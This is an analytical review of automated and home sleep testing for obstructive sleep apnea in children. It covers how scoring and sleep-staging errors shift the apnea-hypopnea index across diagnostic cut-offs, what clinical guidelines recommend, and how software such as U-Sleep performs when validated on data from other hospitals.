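In every study in the table that reported an AUROC, the AUROC was higher at a cut-off of 5 events per hour than at 1, and higher still at 10 where the study tested it. One reason is that small errors matter more near the lowest cut-off. If software overestimates the index by 2 events per hour, it will diagnose OSA in a healthy child with an index of 0.5, but a child with an index of 20 will still be in the severe range.

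Mild cases also include many events that these tests detect poorly. All the children with mild OSA in the Perth study had frequent arousals and restless sleep, and Ohn and colleagues point out that a blocked airway can wake a child briefly without lowering oxygen. An airflow signal does not fully solve the problem. Jiménez-García and colleagues examined which parts of the recordings influenced their network and found that it relied on sudden stops in airflow and on oxygen drops, and often ignored hypopneas that ended only in an arousal.

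Without an EEG, the software also has to estimate how long the child slept. Suppose a child has 40 events during 7.5 hours of sleep in a 9-hour recording. The true index is 5.3 events per hour, but dividing by the recording time gives 4.4, which changes the classification from moderate OSA to mild. If 8 of the 40 events caused only an arousal and the test missed them, the index falls further, to 3.6.

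García-Vicente and colleagues first divided the number of events by recording time, which made the index too low, and then corrected it with a second statistical model. This correction can work well on average but be wrong for a child who lies awake for an unusually long time. The QSA600 estimates sleep from breathing, movement and pulse. Its average error in sleep time was close to zero, but the limits of agreement were nearly an hour in each direction. *Automatic Sleep Staging in Children with Sleep Apnea using Photoplethysmography* (Vaquerizo-Villar, Alvarez and colleagues, 2021) used the pulse wave alone to distinguish wake, REM and non-REM sleep. Its network labeled 78.2% of epochs correctly, with a kappa of 0.57.

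Part of the apparent improvement at higher cut-offs comes from measuring performance by accuracy, which depends on how many children reach the cut-off. The ECG network's accuracy rose from 76% at a cut-off of 1 to 87% at 5 and 92% at 10. But 234 of the 299 test recordings had an AHI of at least 1, so a program that diagnosed OSA in every child would have been 78% accurate, slightly better than the network. At a cut-off of 10, a program that never diagnosed severe OSA would have been 86% accurate. The network did better than that but missed 19 of the 41 severe cases. It was most useful at a cut-off of 5, where giving every child the same diagnosis would have been at most 70% accurate.

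### Automatic scoring of home recordings

Most home tests for children are level 3 tests, which record airflow, breathing effort, pulse and oxygen but not EEG. Tan and Kaditis report that about 90% of recordings are usable when parents attach the sensors. In the validation studies they reviewed, unattended level 3 tests at home detected moderate or severe OSA with a sensitivity of 62 to 100% and a specificity of 93 to 100%. *Alternatives to Polysomnography for the Diagnosis of Pediatric Obstructive Sleep Apnea*, a 2023 review, cites a pooled sensitivity of 74% and specificity of 90% for detecting OSA in children.

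These figures do not show that automatic scoring is safe, because the level 3 results that Tan and Kaditis describe as reliable in otherwise healthy children come from tests that trained professionals set up, supervise and score by hand.

Manual and automatic scoring agreed very poorly in a direct comparison in children. *Agreement between manual and automatic analyses of home sleep examinations*, by Ørntoft, Andersen and Homøe, covered 51 home recordings from Danish children and adolescents with a median age of 13.6, all overweight or obese and previously diagnosed with OSA. A technologist scored each recording by hand, and the Noxturnal 5.1 software scored it with an algorithm designed for children. The median index was 2.7 events per hour by hand and 11.9 by software.

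The software gave a higher index than the technologist for every child and put 43 of the 51 (84.3%) in the wrong severity group. Of the 21 children whom the technologist scored as normal, the software classed 10 as severe, 9 as moderate and 2 as mild.

Almost all of the excess came from obstructive apneas. The software scored a median of 9.2 per hour, compared with 0.1 by hand. The hypopnea counts were similar on average. The Danish team wondered whether the software had trouble measuring two breaths, but noted that this would affect both apneas and hypopneas. Mouth breathing is a more likely explanation, because the device measured airflow only through a tube at the nostrils. Tan and Kaditis list mouth breathing among the causes of false events in home tests.

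The study had no PSG and only one technologist, and it tested an old version of the software, so its error rates may not apply to current products. *Agreement between automated and manual scoring* (Khadadah, Alanazi and colleagues, 2026), which did not focus on children, found errors in the opposite direction. Automatic scoring gave too low an index and underestimated severity in up to 44.5% of moderate cases. A laboratory therefore can't assume that errors will be the same in different products, or in children and adults.

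Newer equipment can record EEG at home. Fox, Shihab and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Sleep Testing for Children*, tested a wearable system from Dormotech that records brain activity, eye movement and muscle tone as well as breathing. Twenty-four children aged 6 to 17 wore it alongside standard PSG equipment, and the two systems gave the same severity grade for 22 of them. Both disagreements were between normal breathing and mild OSA. In one, standard equipment gave an AHI of 0.2 and the wearable gave 2.1.

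Technologists scored both recordings by hand, so this result supports the sensors but doesn't test automated scoring. The children slept in a laboratory under supervision, and some authors work for the manufacturer. If the system works as well at home, scorers could see arousals and measure sleep time, which would remove two major weaknesses of level 3 tests.

### Testing on several nights

Home tests are cheap and simple enough to repeat, which matters because a child's breathing varies from night to night. *Exploring nightly variability in sleep apnea* (Magnusdottir, Ingolfsdottir and colleagues, 2026) analyzed three consecutive nights of SleepImage ring recordings from 200 of the Akureyri children. Between the first and second nights, 101 children changed severity group. Of the 58 with an index of 5 or more on the first night, only 29 had an index that high on the second.

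The share of children with moderate or severe OSA rose from 29% on the first night to 50% when the team used each child's worst night of the three. Magnusdottir and colleagues suggest that testing on several nights may improve diagnosis. However, random errors by the ring would produce a similar rise, because each extra night is another chance for an error to push a child's result over the cut-off. The study had no PSG for comparison, so it can't separate real changes between nights from measurement errors.

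The paper cites an earlier comparison of the same method with PSG, which found a sensitivity of 88 to 95% and a specificity of 84 to 97%. That study used recordings from CHAT, a laboratory trial, so it did not test the ring at home.

The counts from Akureyri are also inconsistent. In the new analysis, 86 of the 200 children had an index of 5 or more on the worse of their first two nights. Ingolfsdottir and colleagues reported 22.7% for the whole group of 371, or about 84 children. A subgroup can't contain more cases than the full group if the team scored and selected the nights the same way in both analyses. At least one author works for the ring's manufacturer. An independent study with PSG on the same nights would help show how much of the variation is real.

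### Selecting children for PSG and ruling out disease

The best use of a simpler test is to decide which children need PSG soonest. Suppose 100 children like those in Perth are waiting for PSG, and 18 of them have moderate or severe OSA. At its published sensitivity and specificity, the wrist oximeter would flag about 34 children, including 14 of the 18. If those 34 had PSG first, it would find those 14 cases, compared with about 6 if 34 children were chosen at random. The four children the oximeter missed would wait longer but would still have PSG.

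A positive result is usually not reliable enough to replace PSG. In this example, 20 of the 34 flagged children would not have moderate or severe OSA. At a cut-off of 5 events per hour, the 80% specificity in Martinot and colleagues' results implies about 24 false positives among the 120 children below the cut-off, compared with 18 true positives, although they describe the false-positive rate as minimal, at 10%.

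Using a negative result to rule out OSA is riskier. At a cut-off of 1 event per hour, the published figures imply that OSA was present in about a quarter of the children who tested negative with the radar device, nearly a quarter of those who tested negative with the jaw sensor, and more than half of those who tested negative with the ECG network. These shares would be lower in groups where OSA is less common than it was in each study. But children referred for a sleep study are a high-risk group, so the problem matters for clinics that would use these tests.

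Lowering the cut-off can prevent missed cases, but then very few children test negative. In Perth, a cut-off of one oxygen drop per hour identified every child with moderate or severe OSA, but only 6 of the 62 others tested negative.

Tan and Kaditis argue that underestimating severity often does little harm. A child with OSA who also has high blood pressure or problems at school may need treatment even if the index is low, so grading moderate disease as mild would not change the decision. They are more concerned about overestimating severity, which could lead to unnecessary surgery for mild OSA that might have gone away without treatment. They recommend PSG whenever the home result doesn't fit the child's symptoms. This is a good argument for home testing when a physician already suspects OSA and will act on the symptoms, but it doesn't support sending a child home because an automated index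 was normal.

The evidence is weakest for the children who are hardest to test. Tan and Kaditis found no studies comparing level 3 home tests with PSG in children under 2. They describe a study of children with neuromuscular disease in which home tests graded a third of the moderate or severe cases as mild. Most home devices do not measure carbon dioxide, so they can miss hypoventilation in these children.

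### What clinical guidance recommends

The AASM has the strictest position. The *American Academy of Sleep Medicine Position Paper* (2017) advises against using home tests to diagnose OSA in anyone under 18, but leaves the final decision to the clinician. The AASM's *Position Statements* list no replacement among the entries from August 2022 to November 2025.

In the newest guideline, published in March 2026, the Canadian Thoracic Society (2026) and the Canadian Sleep Society kept PSG as the standard test but accepted level 3 home testing as a second choice for otherwise healthy children over 5 who cannot get PSG. This includes children who live near no suitable laboratory, or who face too long a wait or too high a cost. Physicians may use oximetry to support an assessment but not to diagnose OSA by itself. The societies advise against other alternative tests, even as additional evidence,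 which seems to exclude the ECG, jaw-movement and radar methods for now.

The guideline panel reviewed 250 articles. Of these, 62% excluded children with other medical conditions and only 13% included children under 2, according to the abstract reproduced in Medthority's *Diagnosis of obstructive sleep apnea in children* (2026).

British guidance gives simpler tests a larger role. Evans, Gibson and Bennett (2023), in *BTS Guideline for diagnosing and monitoring paediatric sleep-disordered breathing*, say physicians can consider oximetry as the first test for children without other conditions. In children over 2, more than seven 3-point oxygen drops or more than four 4-point drops per hour suggest a problem. The guideline also allows home tests that record breathing and oxygen without an EEG. A separate British Thoracic Society statement, *BTS publishes new Guideline on Paediatric Sleep-disordered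 Breathing*, says diagnosis does not generally require PSG. *Diagnosis and Treatment of Sleep Apnea in Children* reports that European guidance also accepts a test without an EEG as an alternative if it takes place in a hospital.

British and Canadian physicians would therefore start with different tests, but normal oximetry is not enough to rule out OSA under either guideline. If oximetry is normal and the physician still suspects a problem, Evans and colleagues suggest a fuller study of breathing to look for mild OSA. They advise particular caution with children under 2, who often have central pauses that lower oxygen. They also warn against basing decisions on the AHI alone.

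## Which scoring errors can change a child's diagnosis or treatment?

A scoring error affects a child's care only if it changes what a physician does. Whether it does depends largely on how close the child's result is to a cut-off and which decision the physician is making. Two false hypopneas can move a child into a higher severity grade, but software may mislabel dozens of N2 epochs as N3 without affecting treatment.

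### Small errors near a cut-off

A child who sleeps for 7.5 hours and has 8 obstructive events has an OAHI of 8 / 7.5, or 1.07, which is mild OSA under the usual grading. If the software scores 45 minutes of quiet wakefulness as sleep, it divides the same 8 events by 8.25 hours and reports 0.97, which is normal.

A second child also sleeps for 7.5 hours but has 36 events. The index is 4.8, at the top of the mild range. Two false hypopneas bring the total to 38 and the index to 5.1, which is moderate OSA.

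Staging errors change the index more as OSA gets worse, while the effect of each counting error stays the same. In a child who sleeps 7.5 hours, each false or missed event changes the index by 0.13 events per hour. Wrongly scoring an extra 45 minutes as sleep lowers any index by 9%. That would lower an index of 1 by only 0.1, but it would take a child with 78 events from 10.4 to 9.5, and so from severe to moderate OSA.

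An error of 45 minutes is probably uncommon. Even the adult-trained network that Baumert and colleagues tested on children usually overestimated total sleep time by no more than 5%. A 5% overestimate would leave the first child at 1.02, just inside the mild range.

Scoring wake as sleep can also raise the index. Scorers count events only during sleep, and an awake child's breathing becomes irregular with every movement or swallow. Software that scores wake as sleep may count an irregularity as an event. For the first child, a single false event would bring the index back up to 1.09, which is almost right even though both the staging and the event count would be wrong.

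### How other errors change the index

The next table shows invented examples of children who each sleep for 7.5 hours.

| Error | Correct index | Reported index | Change in grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed arousals remove 4 of 40 events | 5.3 | 4.8 | Moderate to mild |
| Half of 90 minutes of REM sleep scored as wake, hiding 15 of 40 events | 5.3 | 3.7 | Moderate to mild |
| 10-second minimum removes 15 of 45 events | 6.0 | 4.0 | Moderate to mild |
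| 6 central apneas labeled obstructive, on top of 33 obstructive events | 4.4 | 5.2 | Mild to moderate |
| False oxygen drops turn 5 harmless dips in airflow into hypopneas, on top of 72 events | 9.6 | 10.3 | Moderate to severe |

How much missed arousals matter depends on the definition of a hypopnea. The PATS trial accepted either an arousal or an oxygen drop, according to its main report, *Adenotonsillectomy for Snoring and Mild Sleep Apnea in Children* (Redline, Cook and colleagues, 2023). CHAT's AHI included only hypopneas with an oxygen drop, according to *Characteristics of Children Likely to Have Spontaneous Resolution of Obstructive Sleep Apnea*. Software that missed every arousal could therefore have matched CHAT's hypopnea count while missing many of the hypopneas in PATS.

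During REM sleep, breaths become shallower and the reflexes that protect the airway weaken, so obstructive events often cluster there. If software scores REM sleep as wake, it drops those events. If it scores REM sleep as N1 or N2, the overall index stays the same but the cluster disappears from the report. The child in the second row of the table had 30 events in 90 minutes of REM sleep, a rate of 20 per hour, which can't be seen from the overall index of 5.3. A child who happens to get little REM sleep may have a misleadingly low index, and software that wrongly labels other stages as REM would hide the reason.

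Scoring rules written for adults exclude short events, which are most common in young children. In *Obstructive Apnea and Hypopnea Length in Normal Children and Adolescents*, DelRosso, Panek and colleagues (2021) measured events in 268 children aged 1 to 18 referred by their physicians for snoring. Apneas in REM sleep averaged 7.1 seconds in one-year-olds and about 11 seconds at ages 6 to 8. They suggested that a 10-second minimum might suit children over 6 and judged adult criteria accurate for teenagers.

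The data support this less well than they seem to, because DelRosso and colleagues averaged the events within each child before comparing children. A child whose apneas average 11 seconds may have many that last 7 or 8. Even at ages 13 and 15, apneas in REM sleep averaged only 10.1 and 10.5 seconds, although each figure comes from seven children. A 10-second minimum would probably remove a fair number of events at those ages too.

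Artifacts can add or remove hypopneas, and they can distort the nadir, the lowest oxygen reading of the night, which physicians also consider. Because the nadir comes from a single moment, one false reading of 74% from a loose sensor can replace a true low of 88%. A filter that discards readings taken during movement may delete the true low at the end of a long apnea, making the reported nadir too high.

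The AHI does not include hypoventilation, so a child can have an index near zero while carbon dioxide exceeds the pediatric limit. Software that reports only sleep stages and breathing events would report this study as normal. Raised carbon dioxide may also be relevant to daytime problems, since the review *The Effect of Adenotonsillectomy on Children's Behavior and Cognitive Performance* cites a study in which it correlated with behavioral outcomes.

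### Which decisions depend on the result?

The usual first treatment for OSA in children is adenotonsillectomy, the removal of the tonsils and adenoids. *Tonsillectomy in Children* (Mitchell, 2019), the guideline of the US academy of ear, nose and throat surgeons, advises clinicians to recommend tonsillectomy when PSG has documented OSA. It recommends PSG before surgery only when the child is under 2 or has a condition such as obesity, Down syndrome or a neuromuscular disorder, or when the need for surgery is uncertain or the examination doesn't fit the reported symptoms.

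Many operations go ahead without a sleep study, so scoring errors cannot affect them. Physicians usually skip the test before removing the adenoids alone, according to *Indications for Adenoidectomy and Tonsillectomy for Obstructive Sleep Apnea*. But children who do have a sleep study are often those whose other evidence is unclear or whose surgery is riskier, so an error is more likely to change their treatment.

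The main alternative to surgery for mild disease is watchful waiting, in which physicians treat problems such as allergies, follow the child's symptoms and may repeat the sleep study. *Is watchful waiting an alternative to adenotonsillectomy in children* (Kuhle, Poets and Urschitz, 2026) reviewed five randomized trials with 1,287 children. In the four that reported recovery, OSA resolved without surgery in 44 to 55% of the children who waited. Many children dropped out of some of these trials, so the true rates are uncertain. Kuhle and colleagues conclude that waiting is an option for young, nonobese white children with mild OSA. If two false hypopneas raise a child's index from 4.8 to 5.1, the child's OSA no longer counts as mild, and the physician may recommend surgery instead.

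Mitchell's guideline recommends an overnight stay after surgery for children under 3 and for those with severe OSA, defined as at least 10 obstructive events per hour, a lowest oxygen saturation below 80%, or both. A single falsely low oxygen reading can therefore put a child in the severe group even if the event count is correct.

The nadir seems to be more informative than the AHI. *Identifying High-Risk Children Safe for Same-Day Discharge After Tonsillectomy* (Ho, Kou and colleagues, 2026) covers 304 children with obesity and severe OSA at one US hospital. Of these, 36 (11.8%) had a severe event, defined as intensive care, breathing support or a stay of more than 48 hours. The median nadir was 69.5% in these children and 84% in the others, and the nadir predicted severe events better than the AHI did. Tan and Kaditis also report that measures of falling oxygen, rather than the AHI, predict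 breathing complications after surgery.

Ho and colleagues propose that children with an AHI below 25 and an oxygen nadir above 85% could be candidates for going home the same day. If hospitals adopted this rule, a high-risk child could be sent home because an oxygen reading was deleted. The evidence for the rule is also weaker than its published negative predictive value of 99.5% suggests, because that figure measures how well the rule matched the team's own statistical model, not how well it predicted actual complications. The model placed only seven children in the lowest-risk group. Fewer than 5% of the children who met the rule had a severe event, and the team calls for a prospective test before hospitals use it.

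OSA often persists after surgery. *Adenotonsillectomy Versus Watchful Waiting for Children with Obstructive Sleep Apnea Syndrome* reports that it does so in 13 to 29% of low-risk children and up to 75% of higher-risk groups, such as children with extreme obesity or malformations of the face and airway. Ehsan (2024) notes in *Management of Persistent Post-adenotonsillectomy Obstructive Sleep Apnea in Children* that two older guidelines recommend continuous positive airway pressure (CPAP) for children with persistent OSA. A CPAP machine holds the throat open by blowing air through a mask.

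A scoring error before surgery can make persistent OSA harder to find. *Trends in Diagnosing Obstructive Sleep Apnea in Pediatrics* lists the AASM's indications for PSG, which include a follow-up study after surgery for children who had moderate or severe OSA beforehand. If missed arousals lower a child's index from 5.3 to 4.8, the child no longer counts as having moderate OSA and loses that reason for a second study. The AASM also recommends PSG for setting the level of positive airway pressure. Staff raise the pressure until breathing is normal, so software that misses hypopneas can make too low a pressure look sufficient.

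When central apneas are frequent, or when a child hypoventilates without an obvious cause, physicians may look for a problem in the brainstem, often with an MRI scan. If software labels central apneas as obstructive, the child may have throat surgery that cannot correct the cause, and the neurological investigation may be delayed. If a belt slips and stops registering breathing effort, software may instead label obstructive apneas as central. A child with large tonsils may then have an unnecessary scan, for which young children often need sedation.

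### Does the index predict which children benefit from surgery?

Small errors in the AHI may hardly matter, because the AHI is arguably a poor guide to symptoms and to the benefits of treatment. The two largest trials of adenotonsillectomy, CHAT and PATS, considerably support this argument. In both, researchers randomly assigned children to early surgery or watchful waiting. *A Randomized Trial of Adenotonsillectomy for Childhood Sleep Apnea* (Marcus, Moore and colleagues, 2013) reported the results of CHAT, and Redline and colleagues reported those of PATS.

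| | CHAT | PATS |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 464, aged 5 to 9 | 459, aged 3 to 12 |
| Breathing at the start | Obstructive AHI of at least 2, or at least 1 obstructive apnea per hour | Habitual snoring, with an obstructive AHI below 3 |
| Follow-up | 7 months | 12 months |
| Main tests of attention and executive function | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Symptoms and quality of life | Improved more with surgery | Improved more with surgery |
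| Sleep study at follow-up | Normal in 79% with surgery and 46% with waiting | AHI above the trial's entry limit of 3 in 1.3% with surgery and 13.2% with waiting |

In CHAT, the average score for attention and executive function (the mental skills used to plan and control behavior) rose by 7.1 points with surgery and 5.1 with waiting, on a scale where the population average is 100. Surgery improved breathing much more clearly, but changes in the AHI were not consistently related to changes in the other outcomes. Children who started with more severe OSA did not gain more from surgery in behavior or symptoms.

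PATS gives even stronger reason to question the index. The median AHI at the start was only 0.5, and 72% of the children were below 1, so most did not have OSA by the usual definition. Surgery still helped them. Almost 80% of each group started with at least one questionnaire score high enough to cause concern, and a year later the share was 38% with surgery and 65% with waiting. A later analysis found that surgery also reduced the children's overall use of health care, according to Mass General Brigham's *Adenotonsillectomy for children with sleep apnea*.

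Parents knew which treatment their child had received, which may have influenced their answers. This is unlikely to explain all of the reported benefit, because teachers in CHAT also reported greater improvement with surgery on one of two behavior scales. In PATS, blood pressure fell in children who had surgery and rose in those who waited. However, the surgery group started with higher systolic pressure (an average of the 64th percentile, compared with the 58th), so some of the difference may come from unusually high readings returning toward normal.

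A child's sleep study can return to normal without the child feeling better. Kuhle and colleagues cite an analysis of the CHAT children who waited, in which OSA resolved in 42%, but symptoms improved meaningfully in only 15% of the children who had significant symptoms at the start.

Random scoring errors could have hidden a real link between the AHI and symptoms, but they are probably not the main explanation. A central reading center scored the recordings in each trial, and scorers' AHIs agreed closely in CHAT's reliability check. Night-to-night variation is more likely to have weakened the link, because each assessment used only one night of recording.

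These results are reassuring for a child whose index falls from 1.07 to 0.97, because the expected benefit of surgery is about the same on either side of the cutoff. Redline and colleagues conclude that a low AHI does not rule out a benefit. A physician who gives most weight to symptoms would treat the child the same way at either value.

But not all physicians work like that, and guidelines still use cut-offs to decide who has OSA, who stays overnight and who needs a second study. If clinicians act on a cut-off, a scoring error that moves a child's index across it can change treatment, even when the index is a poor guide to symptoms. The error then makes a decision that already rests on weak evidence more arbitrary.

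The objection also applies only to the AHI, not to oxygen readings, carbon dioxide or the difference between central and obstructive events. The trials don't show that missing severe disease is harmless, because CHAT excluded children with an AHI above 30 or with oxygen saturation below 90% for at least 2% of the night, and PATS enrolled only children with few obstructive events.

### A missed severe case compared with a false diagnosis

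The main harm of a false diagnosis is unnecessary surgery. In PATS, 5 of the 231 children assigned to early surgery (2.2%) had bleeding serious enough to need treatment, and none had lasting harm. At that rate, 100 unnecessary operations would cause about two such bleeds. Every child would also face pain and the risks of anesthesia, and every family would face expense. Some of these children would still benefit because they snore and have symptoms, but a child with no symptoms has little to gain.

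Missing a mild case is usually less harmful if the child is still monitored. Over 12 months, 7.2% of the PATS children who waited progressed to an AHI of 5 or more, and 2.6% worsened enough for the trial's medical monitor to count the treatment as a failure. Those children had regular assessments, but a family given a normal result may not come back, and the child could get worse without anyone noticing.

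Missing a severe case is more dangerous, because a breathing emergency at home is far worse than an unneeded night in hospital. The child may go untreated, or may have surgery and go home the same night without monitoring. Among the 304 children in Ho and colleagues' study, 20 went to intensive care and 17 needed breathing support, even though the hospital knew that all of them had severe OSA and could prepare for complications. These rates may overstate the danger for other children, because all 304 were obese and some may have gone to intensive care as a precaution.

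The scoring errors most likely to move a child across a cut-off are usually less harmful than larger errors. Children with indexes of 9.5 and 10.4 have nearly the same disease, so a small error that changes either child's grade changes the plan but puts few children in serious danger. Software would have to miss more than 60% of events to lower an index of 25 below the severe cut-off of 10. Ordinary disagreement over borderline hypopneas would not cause such a large error, but a failed sensor, an adult rule applied to a toddler or a night of REM sleep scored as wake could. These failures may be too rare to affect the average accuracy reported in a validation study. Small errors in the oxygen nadir can be more serious, because deleting a single reading can hide a dangerous drop.

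### Infants and children with other conditions

Much of the evidence above comes from otherwise healthy children over 3. The American Academy of Pediatrics' guideline on OSA doesn't cover infants under one, central apnea, Down syndrome or neuromuscular disorders (NEJM Clinician, *AAP Clinical Practice Guideline*, 2012). With less general guidance for these children, physicians depend more on each child's sleep study. Staging software also agrees with clinicians least in infants, and less in children with epilepsy than in other children.

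In infants, the main risks are missing short events and mistaking normal central apneas for disease. DelRosso and colleagues cite reference values for one-month-olds in which obstructive apneas lasted a median of 5.1 seconds, so a 10-second minimum would exclude more than half of them. These infants averaged 4.1 central apneas and 0.8 obstructive events per hour. If software labeled a quarter of the central apneas as obstructive, the OAHI would rise from 0.8 to 1.8, and a typical infant would appear to have mild OSA. If it mislabeled all of them, the OAHI would be 4.9.

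A normal report calls for more caution in children with Down syndrome because OSA is so common among them. Suppose software detects 90% of OSA cases and correctly clears 90% of children without OSA. If a fifth of the children tested have OSA, which is roughly the share among children who snore, about 3% of the normal reports would be wrong. If half have it, 10% would be wrong with the same accuracy.

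Children with neuromuscular disease may hypoventilate all night. Their muscles may also be so weak that the belts barely move during an obstruction, which makes the event look central. If the laboratory does not analyze carbon dioxide, the physician may miss a child who needs a machine to support their breathing, or may recommend tonsil surgery that leaves the main problem untreated.

Surgery can be riskier for children with neurological conditions. *Outcomes After Tonsillectomy in Children With Angelman Syndrome* reports that oxygen fell below 90% within 24 hours of surgery in 7 of 12 patients with this genetic disorder, which impairs development and often causes epilepsy. In an earlier study of tonsillectomy in children generally, the rate was 7.2%. Twelve patients are too few for a precise estimate, but the gap is very large. A false "mild" grade could be especially harmful if it led the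 hospital to send such a child home early. Ho and colleagues excluded children with Down syndrome or neuromuscular disorders, so their proposed rule for going home the same day does not apply to those children.

In a child with epilepsy, a seizure can interrupt breathing and lower oxygen. Software may correctly mark a central apnea without detecting the seizure that caused it. Staging programs such as Pediatric SleepNet have no label for a seizure. If nobody reads the EEG, the physician may investigate the child's breathing when the child needs a change in epilepsy treatment.

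## What must tests on data from other hospitals show?

A program can agree well with the clinicians at one hospital and much less with those at another. Kevat and colleagues found that U-Sleep's median kappa was 0.50 in infants aged 3 to 12 months. In Boston, Tripathi and colleagues found an average of 0.41 at 6 to 12 months, although their infants were slightly older and should have been easier to stage. Results were much closer in school-age children, at 0.73 for ages 5 to 12 and 0.71 for ages 10 to 11. The comparison is rough because one team reported medians and the other averages, and they may have run different versions of the program.

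A developer who trains and tests a program at one hospital won't discover such differences. External validation can reveal them because it tests the finished program on recordings from institutions that supplied none of its training data. Besides the program's average performance, hospitals need to know how well it does in the kinds of children they treat and how often it fails badly.

### Why performance changes between hospitals

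An EEG trace is the difference in voltage between two electrodes, so it depends on which two the laboratory pairs. The National Sleep Research Resource (NSRR), the US archive, lists the setup for each of its studies. One adult study paired scalp electrodes with one behind the ear, and another paired electrodes along the middle of the scalp. A slow wave often reaches neighboring electrodes at nearly the same time, so much of it cancels out in the second arrangement. A program trained on the first arrangement may therefore score deep sleep as lighter sleep.

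The two studies also filtered the EEG differently. The first removed frequencies above 35 cycles per second during recording, while the second kept frequencies up to 100. Software can filter a signal further, but it can't restore frequencies removed during recording.

Software filters can also cause problems at hospitals in other countries. Pediatric SleepNet removes the 60 Hz hum of US mains electricity, but mains electricity in Europe and Australia runs at 50 Hz. The program would still remove the 50 Hz hum from the EEG and eye channels, where it discards everything above 35 Hz. It keeps frequencies from 10 to 100 Hz in the chin channel, so the hum would remain there and could look like muscle tone. Tripathi and colleagues tested the network only on US recordings, which could not reveal this problem.

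Oximeters average their readings over different lengths of time. A longer average flattens short oxygen drops, so a 3-point drop may appear as a 2-point drop. Software would then miss the hypopnea even if it applied the scoring rule correctly.

Equipment can differ even within a study with a single protocol. The snore sensor in CHAT varied by site, according to NSRR. NSRR also warns that some laboratories in a multi-site adult study may have recorded airflow or breathing effort below the required sampling rate. Files can also contain errors. NSRR's *Polysomnography introduction* describes two CHAT files that listed their signals in the wrong order until the archive replaced them in 2016. Software that used those labels would have read one sensor's signal as another's.

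Scoring rules also differ. NSRR cautions that measures with the same name, such as the AHI, are not always comparable between studies. In the obstructive index that NSRR lists for CHAT, a hypopnea requires airflow to fall by more than 50%, whereas Boston's technologists required a 30% fall. A program that learned Boston's rule would mark hypopneas that CHAT's scorers correctly left out, and the test would count them as false positives.

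Finally, average kappa can differ between hospitals because they treat children of different ages, even if the software, sensors and scorers are identical. Suppose U-Sleep has an average kappa of 0.50 in infants and 0.73 in school-age children, close to Kevat and colleagues' medians. A hospital with equal numbers of both would have an average of about 0.62, while one with only school-age children would have 0.73.

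A single panel can separate these causes by scoring recordings from both hospitals. If the gap disappears, the original scorers' habits probably caused it. If it remains among children of similar age and diagnosis, the equipment is a more likely cause.

### The independent test of U-Sleep

In *U-Sleep*, Perslev, Darkner and colleagues (2021) trained and evaluated a program on recordings from 15,660 people in 16 clinical studies. They designed it to accept any combination of the usual EEG and eye channels. Kevat and colleagues, a separate group in Australia, tested it on two sets of children's recordings.

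The first set was the 50 excerpts from a quality exercise. U-Sleep's median kappa on them was 0.79, and the trained scorers' was 0.78. The reference was unusually strong because a median of 16 trained people had staged each excerpt.

The median kappa of 0.79 is the highest of nine. The team ran three variants of the program on each of three EEG electrodes, and the results ranged from 0.74 to 0.79. The narrow range is good evidence that the choice of electrode mattered little in these excerpts, but 0.76 would be a more typical figure than 0.79.

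All nine combinations passed the equivalence test, but its margin of 0.13 extended down to a kappa of 0.65. The margin was based on the spread among the scorers' kappas, which depends partly on how much the excerpts differed in difficulty. Adding a few very hard excerpts could therefore widen the margin and make the test even easier to pass.

The excerpts also had little wake, at 6% of epochs, compared with 17% in the Boston collection. Only 21 of the 50 had enough wake to compare how well people and software distinguished it from sleep. In those, the trained scorers' median kappa was 0.86. U-Sleep 1.0 reached 0.87 to 0.89, but U-Sleep 2.0, which was trained on more children's recordings, reached only 0.75 to 0.77, about the same as scorers still in training (0.78). The sample is small, but the result matters because mistaking wake for sleep, or sleep for wake, changes the number of hours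 used to calculate the AHI. The equivalence result covered only five-stage scoring.

The second set was 3,114 full sleep studies from one children's center. The team scored them with U-Sleep 2.0 and left out infants under 3 months.

| Age | Median kappa, five stages | Median kappa, wake or sleep | Median agreement, five stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–12 months | 0.50 | 0.61 | 69% |
| 1–2 years | 0.59 | 0.63 | 73% |
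| 2–5 years | 0.67 | 0.65 | 77% |
| 5–12 years | 0.73 | 0.73 | 80% |
| 12–18 years | 0.69 | 0.69 | 78% |
| All | 0.69 | 0.69 | 78% |

Young children do not explain most of the drop in kappa from 0.79 to 0.69. Children under 2 supplied only about an eighth of the epochs, and kappa was no higher than 0.73 even in the best age group. Kevat and colleagues suspect that scoring is less careful in everyday practice, which may account for some of the rest.

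The team then estimated the separate effects of age, breathing and diagnosis in the 2,794 studies with enough information. Kappa was 0.10 lower in children with at least 5 obstructive events per hour and 0.11 lower in those with at least 5 central events. It was 0.07 lower in children with complex genetic disorders that may alter the EEG, such as Down syndrome. The largest reduction, 0.15, was in children with Rett syndrome or epileptic encephalopathy, which usually make the sleep EEG abnormal. Only 13 children had either diagnosis, and the confidence interval was 0.05 to 0.24.

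Kappa also fell by 0.04 for every 10-point drop in the percentage of the study that the child spent asleep. The statistical model adds these losses together, so for a school-age child with Down syndrome and moderate OSA who also slept 10 points less than usual, kappa would fall by about 0.21, from 0.73 to about 0.52, which is close to the result in infants. Such problems are common in a sleep laboratory, where many patients have OSA. In this sample, 24% of the children had at least 5 obstructive or 5 central events per hour.

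It is still unclear whether U-Sleep does worse than human scorers in these groups. Kevat and colleagues point out that human scorers also agree less when breathing events and arousals are frequent. A large panel scored the excerpts, but there was no information on the children's ages. The clinical recordings came with ages and diagnoses, but only one center had scored them. To settle the question, a panel would have to score recordings from infants and children with OSA or neurological conditions.

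Kevat and colleagues consider U-Sleep suitable for clinical use in children if a trained person reviews all of its staging, taking particular care with the groups where it did worse. Their data support the need for review more strongly than the claim of equivalence, because they did not test equivalence separately in those groups.

These figures come from the August 2024 preprint. One of its supplementary tables lists the same number of wake epochs, 39,039, for ages 1 to 2 and ages 5 to 12, which is probably a copying error. The kappas in the main tables do not depend on that count.

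### How leakage makes a program look better

Leakage occurs when information from the test recordings influences the program before the test. The most common source is a child with more than one sleep study. The child's EEG is likely to look similar on different nights, and the same illness may affect each recording. If one recording is in the training set and another is in the test set, the program has already learned from that child, which gives it an advantage it won't have with a new patient.

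Repeat studies are common enough that splitting recordings at random can put many patients in both the training and test sets. In the Boston collection, Tripathi and colleagues counted 2,153 patients with at least two studies, and these patients supplied a third of all the recordings. If a developer randomly assigned three-quarters of the recordings to training and the rest to testing, more than a quarter of the test recordings would come from patients who were also in the training set. The Boston team avoided this by keeping all of a patient's recordings in the same set.

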